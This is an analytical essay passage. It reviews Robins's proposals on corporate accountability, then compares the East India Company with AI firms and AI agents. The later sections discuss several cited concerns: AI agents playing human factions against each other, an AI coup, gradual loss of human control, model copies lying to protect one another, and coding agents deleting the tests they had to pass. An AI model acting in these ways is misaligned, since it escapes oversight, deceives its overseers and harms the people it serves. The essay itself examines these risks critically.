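Burke was more interested in accountability than in competition. He argued that every commercial privilege was a trust, and that the Company must answer to Parliament for its use of the charter Parliament had granted. If the Company abused that trust, Parliament could take the charter back. This is a good answer to the claim that the charter was property Parliament could not touch. But it depends on Parliament judging honestly, and many members had owned Company shares or bought their seats with money made in India. Burke also never doubted that Britain should rule Bengal.

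George Dempster, a Scottish MP, had been a director of the Company and had failed to persuade his colleagues to give up its territories. In the 1783 debate on Fox's bill, he said that Britain should make an Indian prince king and "leave India to itself". He had no plan for how to do this, and choosing India's king would have been another imperial act. Still, his was the only one of the three remedies that would have stopped Britain from taxing people who had no say in their government. Hardly anyone in Parliament supported him. Robins admires Dempster but takes his own proposals mainly from Smith and Burke.

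### A duty to do no harm

Robins would start by changing company law to oblige directors to run their companies without harming society or the environment. Investors would have a matching duty not to cause harm through the returns they demand. Companies would have to check their operations for compliance, harmful industries might get time to change, and the state could revoke a company's licence for gross misconduct. Robins intends these changes to address the speculative flaw, since executives and shareholders can now profit from risks while other people bear the harm.

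But almost every business does some harm. Airlines pollute, and a good new shop may bankrupt the one next door. So a court would have to decide which harms were worth the benefits, and specific laws on pollution or workplace safety usually do this better. The duty on investors is even harder to enforce, because someone with a pension fund may own tiny pieces of thousands of companies.

When Robins wrote, Britain had already taken a small step with the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to promote the company's success for its shareholders while having "regard to" employees, communities and the environment. Robins calls this a duty to think but not to act, and the courts have since shown how little directors must do to meet it. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned a few Shell shares, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy.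 The judge was unwilling to second-guess how the directors balanced climate risk against other business concerns.

### A world competition authority

Robins's second proposal addresses monopoly. He wants a global competition authority, independent of the World Trade Organization, to break up the most damaging cartels and combinations of companies. It would grow out of international investigations into the commodity trades on which poor countries depend. Robins notes that three companies controlled 45 per cent of the world's coffee roasting and four accounted for 40 per cent of cocoa grinding. Meanwhile, national governments would apply a "standstill" to prevent further concentration, and then a "rollback" to open up markets that a few firms already dominated.

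Governments are unlikely to let an international body break up their own most successful companies, and an authority strong enough to do it would itself need oversight. The standstill is also very blunt, since some mergers lower costs. Three coffee roasters with less than half the market have far less power than a company that could legally exclude its rivals.

No such authority exists, and action against large companies remains national or regional. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but the next year he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Robins cites Rupert Murdoch's failed bid for the broadcaster BSkyB as an example of successful resistance, and says Parliament voted to block it in 2010. In fact Murdoch's company withdrew the bid in July 2011, shortly before the Commons debated it. Public anger over phone hacking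 at one of the company's newspapers did more to stop the bid than competition law did.

### Rafael's law

To address the lack of an automatic remedy, Robins proposes what he calls "Rafael's law". Every country should ensure that people harmed by a company can take it to court where the harm happened, where the company is registered, or in an international court. He also wants clearer rules on when companies are liable, and he regrets that most existing cases can lead only to damages, not criminal punishment.

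Robins's main hope was an American law of 1789 that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the energy company Unocal settled a case brought under it by 15 Burmese villagers, who alleged forced labour, rape and murder by soldiers during the building of its pipeline. The US Supreme Court has since ruled out most such suits. It held in 2013 that the law does not normally cover conduct abroad, in 2018 that foreign corporations cannot be sued under it, and in 2021 that general corporate decisions made in the United States are not enough to bring abuses abroad within the law.

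British courts have moved the other way. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. It held that a parent company can owe a duty of care to people near a subsidiary's operations if it is sufficiently involved in managing those operations. In 2021 it let Nigerian communities proceed against Shell on similar grounds. These rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, but in November 2025 the High Court found the mining company BHP liable, under Brazilian law, for a dam collapse that had killed 19 people in Brazil ten years earlier. Success in such cases is far from automatic, since victims need lawyers, money and years of patience, much as Rafael did.

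The European Union tried to prevent such harm with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which requires very large companies to identify and address damage to human rights and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains. The directive comes closest to Robins's duty to do no harm, although it applies to companies and not to their investors. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the original version covered fewer than 3,400 corporate groups based in the EU and gave victims a common rule on civil liability.

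In February 2026 the EU narrowed the directive. The European Commission says that it now covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with the same turnover inside the EU. Fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and companies need not comply until July 2029.

The revision's most important change for Rafael's law was to remove the article that required member states to let victims sue for breaches of the directive, as Rühl (2026) explains in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*. Rühl urges governments to create that right anyway. Under the amended rules, victims can still claim full compensation if national law makes the company liable, so their chances may depend on which country they sue in.

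Foreign pressure may weaken the directive further. The EU has promised the United States that the directive will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, as García Esteban notes in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (2026). By August 2026 the US government was pressing for further concessions, according to Abdulla's *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (2026). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), American business groups object that the directive threatens US sovereignty. This is a serious objection to Rafael's law in general, because such a law lets one country's courts and regulators judge what companies do in another. But without some such power, people in countries with weak courts may have nowhere to seek redress.

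## Comparing the Company with AI firms and AI agents

Robins finished his second edition in 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he does not discuss AI. Other writers have since compared the Company with AI firms and AI systems, apparently without drawing on Robins. William Dalrymple does not mention him in his essay on technology firms, and he does not appear in the long published extracts from Allison Stanger's essay or in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remarks about the Company. Their comparisons therefore add no support to Robins's theory, but his history is a good way to check them.

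### Dalrymple and Stanger on technology firms

The historian Dalrymple has written four books about the Company. Robins's first chapter criticised his earlier, warmer picture of it, but Dalrymple's August 2026 essay in The New York Times has none of that warmth. In the essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, he argues that a company can reach a point where it starts taking over the powers of a state, and that America's largest technology firms are heading towards that point.

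Dalrymple's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Russian strikes destroyed the country's ground communications, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple compares Musk's decision with the Company's directors deciding whether to fight the Nawab of Bengal or bribe him. In 2019 he wrote that "neither Facebook nor Shell possesses regiments of infantry", but he now thinks this reassurance belongs to a more innocent age.

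Some of his numbers are less convincing. He compares Nvidia's stock market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's GDP, but market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP measures one year's production. He also says that around one in 20 members of Parliament sat on the Company's board. The Commons had 558 members for most of the eighteenth century, so one in 20 would be about 28 people, but the board had only 24 seats.

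Dalrymple's remedy is strong legislation. He thinks Britain tamed the Company only when the Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, and he says China recently did something similar to its own corporate giants. In 2020, days after Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators, China stopped Ma's company Ant Group from going public. It later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Dalrymple says that the tools still exist but politicians lack the nerve to use them. However, he doesn't say which one he would use on an AI firm, and neither of his models is attractive. He admits that the exploitation of India continued much as before under the Crown, and China's government, which can ruin a businessman over a speech, is no easier to hold to account than he was.

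Stanger, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had made a similar argument in "The AI Raj", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2025. The Raj was British rule in India. She focuses more than Dalrymple on how power changes hands. In the extract included in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, she describes firms taking on public tasks in the name of efficiency, with each gain justifying the next transfer of authority. Her main example is Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff got access to federal payment systems to look for waste. Within weeks there were reports that they could alter government databases. She expects similar transfers of power through the algorithms that control information, through critical infrastructure and through cryptocurrency.

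She worries most about speed, because a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a company can change its software overnight. She wants democracies to reclaim their critical infrastructure, according to the closing passage of (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*. Her model is Taiwan, where thousands of citizens help form policy through an online platform called Pol.is. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* reports that she also points to EuroStack, a European attempt to build independent digital infrastructure. EuroStack fits her diagnosis better than Pol.is does, because a country that consults its citizens well can still depend on someone else's satellites.

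Many contemporaries noticed the Company's transformation in the decisive years, though Stanger says it was so gradual that few did. Speculators rushed to buy the shares within months of hearing about the diwani, and by 1767 the government was demanding part of the proceeds. The Department of Government Efficiency is also an awkward example, because it was part of the government and the president who created it could close it.

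Other scholars have made the comparison more briefly. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes that today's technology firms may lack the Company's economic and military power but arguably have more cultural and political influence. He also says the Company accounted for half of global trade in the early nineteenth century, which is as implausible as Ansell's version of the claim. *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company*, a conversation between Ehrlich and Venkat, adds a likeness the others miss, which is that technology firms have also committed themselves to the cause of knowledge. They have done so by moving into science and education, while the Company's efforts included Hastings's sponsorship of a translation of the Bhagavad Gita. Ehrlich thinks the questions raised by the firms' commitment are hardly new.

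### An argument in three steps

Dalrymple and Stanger share an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Private firms gain powers that the state depends on.
2. The interests of the firms and the state merge, so the state protects the firms.
3. Control therefore comes late, after most of the damage.

The British state depended on the Company. By Dalrymple's figures, the Company was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain by the end of the eighteenth century, a quarter of what the government spent, and Parliament had no other company that could replace it. It is less clear that the American government depends on any one AI firm. Dalrymple's most striking example of dependence is a satellite network, not an AI model. He reports that the Pentagon has contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so it has several suppliers of AI models.

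Anthropic's experience suggests that it matters whether a government can do without a company. In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The president then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. The government acted as though it could manage without Anthropic, whereas Lord North could hardly have treated the East India Company that way in 1773.

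The evidence that corporate and government interests are merging is better. Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections and got an office inside the government. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. The Company's ties to government went further. By Dalrymple's count, about 40 per cent of MPs owned its shares, so many of those deciding whether to rescue it in 1773 had their own money in it.

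The history fits the last step less well. Dalrymple describes the conquest of India between 1756 and 1803 as the work of a private company that answered only to its shareholders. For the last 19 of those years, the Company also answered to Pitt's Board of Control, so government control came fairly early and failed to stop the expansion. The equivalent danger today is a government that controls its AI firms effectively and uses them for bad ends. In the Pentagon dispute, the AI firm was defending limits on the use of force and surveillance that the state wanted removed.

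### The four forces in AI firms

Robins's four forces allow a closer comparison. Finance looks similar in both cases. People who bought Company shares in 1766 were paying for Clive's forecasts of Bengal's revenue, and people who buy shares in AI companies are also paying mostly for future profits. A crash in AI shares would hurt many savers. But the Company had lent its entire capital to the government, and no AI firm is tied to the public finances in that way.

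The difference is much larger in technology, which for Robins includes armed force. The Company could start a war by itself, as it did against Mir Kasim. AI firms sell tools to armies but have no troops and govern no territory. A firm that wanted to force its way into a foreign market would have to persuade a government to use force on its behalf.

AI firms have no legal monopoly, and they compete with each other. A customer who dislikes one model can pay for another, whereas a Bengali weaver in the 1770s could not legally sell certain cloth to anyone but the Company. But competition among a few rich firms offers only limited protection. Universities had largely stopped competing with them by 2022. By then, *Silicon Sovereigns* reports, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

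Regulation is the hardest force to judge, because a rule that restrains a firm may also protect it from competitors. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests.

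Sacks is partly right. A small developer may pay nearly as much for testing and assessments as a large one, so the cost weighs more heavily on the small one. But the waiting period is unlikely to entrench a leader, because it would hold back the firm with the strongest model most and give its rivals time to catch up. Sacks also isn't impartial. According to Dalrymple's essay, he is a venture capitalist who had opposed regulating AI before Trump put him in charge of AI policy.

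A firm's support for a rule is poor evidence of what the rule will do, so it is more useful to ask what the firm gets in return. In 1773 the Company accepted new controls in a settlement that also gave it a loan and a privileged position in the American tea trade. Amodei's outline includes controls but no such loan or privilege. It would begin to resemble the Company's bargains if Congress let only licensed firms build the most powerful models, or shielded firms from lawsuits in exchange for accepting oversight.

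AI firms also have an advantage the Company never had, because their incorporation does not expire. The Company's monopoly lapsed unless Parliament renewed it, which gave Parliament leverage in 1813 and 1833. A modern company continues by default, so it only has to block any vote its critics would need to win. Robins's proposal to revoke licences for gross misconduct would not fully restore that leverage, since somebody would first have to prove the misconduct. A fixed renewal date would come closer, but it would also give every firm a strong reason to buy influence as the date approached, as the Company did.

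### Playing people off against each other

Patel instead uses the Company to explain his worry about what AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with limited supervision, might do once they are far more capable. In August 2025 he discussed this with the economics writer Noah Smith on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025, *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*). His main worry was "the AI playing us off each other" (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*), much as the Company had done with the provinces of India.

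He had explained the idea at more length a few weeks earlier, in Limitless' *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*. Patel expects AI to make human labour obsolete eventually. People would then have to rely on their laws and property, so he wants AI systems to have a reason to work within human institutions. But he thinks this could end disastrously if the systems could deal with each human faction separately. The Company had traded with one Indian province, used its army against another, and ended up controlling the continent.

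He proposes that people play the AIs off against each other. Several companies should stay at the frontier, and their models should monitor each other. He also wants a hotline between the United States and China, so that each can warn the other if, for example, it discovers a failed coup by an AI system. He points out that the Incas could not learn from the Aztecs' defeat because they did not know the Aztecs existed.

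Plassey fits Patel's worry very well, since the Company won it by making deals with leading Bengalis. His remedy fits the history less well, because India had competing European companies and their rivalry only drew more soldiers into its politics. The Company was restrained instead by a local ruler strong enough to punish it. If the analogy holds, rival AI systems would protect people only as long as people could shut any of them down.

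A hotline might help, but warnings are not always enough. The Company's meddling in southern India can hardly have been a secret, yet the conspirators in Bengal believed they could control the Company.

### Does the agency problem carry over?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks fears of this sort ignore what economists know about agents. His Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a slow catastrophe in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or few complaints, and gain influence until people can no longer correct them.

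Hanson treated this as a claim about agency. When an employer can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn extra, which economists call agency rent, and the employer gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. But Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI doubles the value of what people do, they might lose twice as much to their agents and still be much better off.

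Hanson also denied that agents' intelligence was the problem. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, results are noisy, or agents are hard to replace or can coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest losses. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

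Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal. Hanson was therefore assuming that institutions or rivals would also restrain AI, which was the point in dispute.

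One commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless child rulers fell more often than adult ones. The criticism is fair if the question is whether a wider gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. Armstrong's main point still holds, because he only needs to show that agents sometimes take everything when nobody can stop them. Another commenter noticed a weakness in Hanson's evidence. If every agent in a model is already perfectly rational, the model can't show what happens as agents become smarter.

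In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic models and concluded that they give little evidence either way about AI risk. The models rarely pair a weak principal with a much more capable agent, and they usually assume that somebody will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, since they leave out the worst losses in Christiano's story. The models are even less useful for a sudden takeover that the principal never imagined, because the outcome there depends almost entirely on the principal's ignorance. Carlier and Davidson did think that new models could help estimate how much AI agents might gain at people's expense. Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, so if this unawareness mattered much, economists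 would have had good reason to model it already.

The Company is a useful case because it was an agent that escaped its principals' control and also lost control of its own employees. Bengal's conspirators had in effect hired its soldiers, and the diwani formally made it the Mughal emperor's tax collector. Soon neither the emperor nor the Nawab could dismiss it. This supports Armstrong, because the Company had taken control of the Nawab's government, the institution that might have punished it.

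The directors' trouble with their employees supports Hanson for the first century and a half, when, as Erikson found, private trade even helped the Company grow. After Plassey, Hanson's rule of proportion no longer held, because nobody in Bengal could discipline the employees any more, though they were no cleverer than before. By 1772 the Company needed a rescue. Hanson may therefore be right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent dangerous, but a smarter agent is probably better at removing the constraints on it.

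### How AI agents differ from Company clerks

Company officials competed with each other. Philip Francis spent years trying to ruin Hastings and later helped Burke prepare his impeachment. Copies of one AI model are much less likely to inform on each other out of ambition. Patel suggested to Limitless that a model might even lie to help its own copies, which is why he wants a competitor's model to do the monitoring. Hanson lists easy coordination among the things that make agency harder, so copying ought to worry him too. But copying also lets developers test one copy and learn a good deal about the rest, while the directors could not try out a clerk in Bengal before sending him there.

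Slow mail no longer hinders oversight, since a supervisor can stop an AI agent within seconds. But the supervisor must first notice that something is wrong, and agents work much faster than people can read. If someone has to approve every step, the agent loses most of the speed that made it worth using.

Record-keeping is a clearer improvement. The directors depended on letters from the people they were supervising, whereas a developer can log the actions an AI agent takes on its systems, including those the agent doesn't report. Logs are less useful for showing why an agent did something. Patel wants developers to keep as much of a model's reasoning as possible in human language so that people can check it. Even then, someone must be willing to act on what the records show, which the Company's shareholders were unwilling to do in 1764.

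AI agents differ from the Company's employees most in where their goals come from. A clerk arrived in Calcutta already wanting a fortune, and the directors could change only his pay and his chances of getting caught. Developers can shape an AI agent's goals through training, which should be a great advantage, but training rewards whatever they manage to measure. In 2025 Patel described coding agents that deleted the tests their programs were supposed to pass, probably because they had got away with it during training. Adam Smith blamed the situation of the Company's employees, not their character, for their conduct. Situation and character are harder to separate in AI, because a model's situation during training helps form its character, and it may keep the habits it learned long after its situation has changed.
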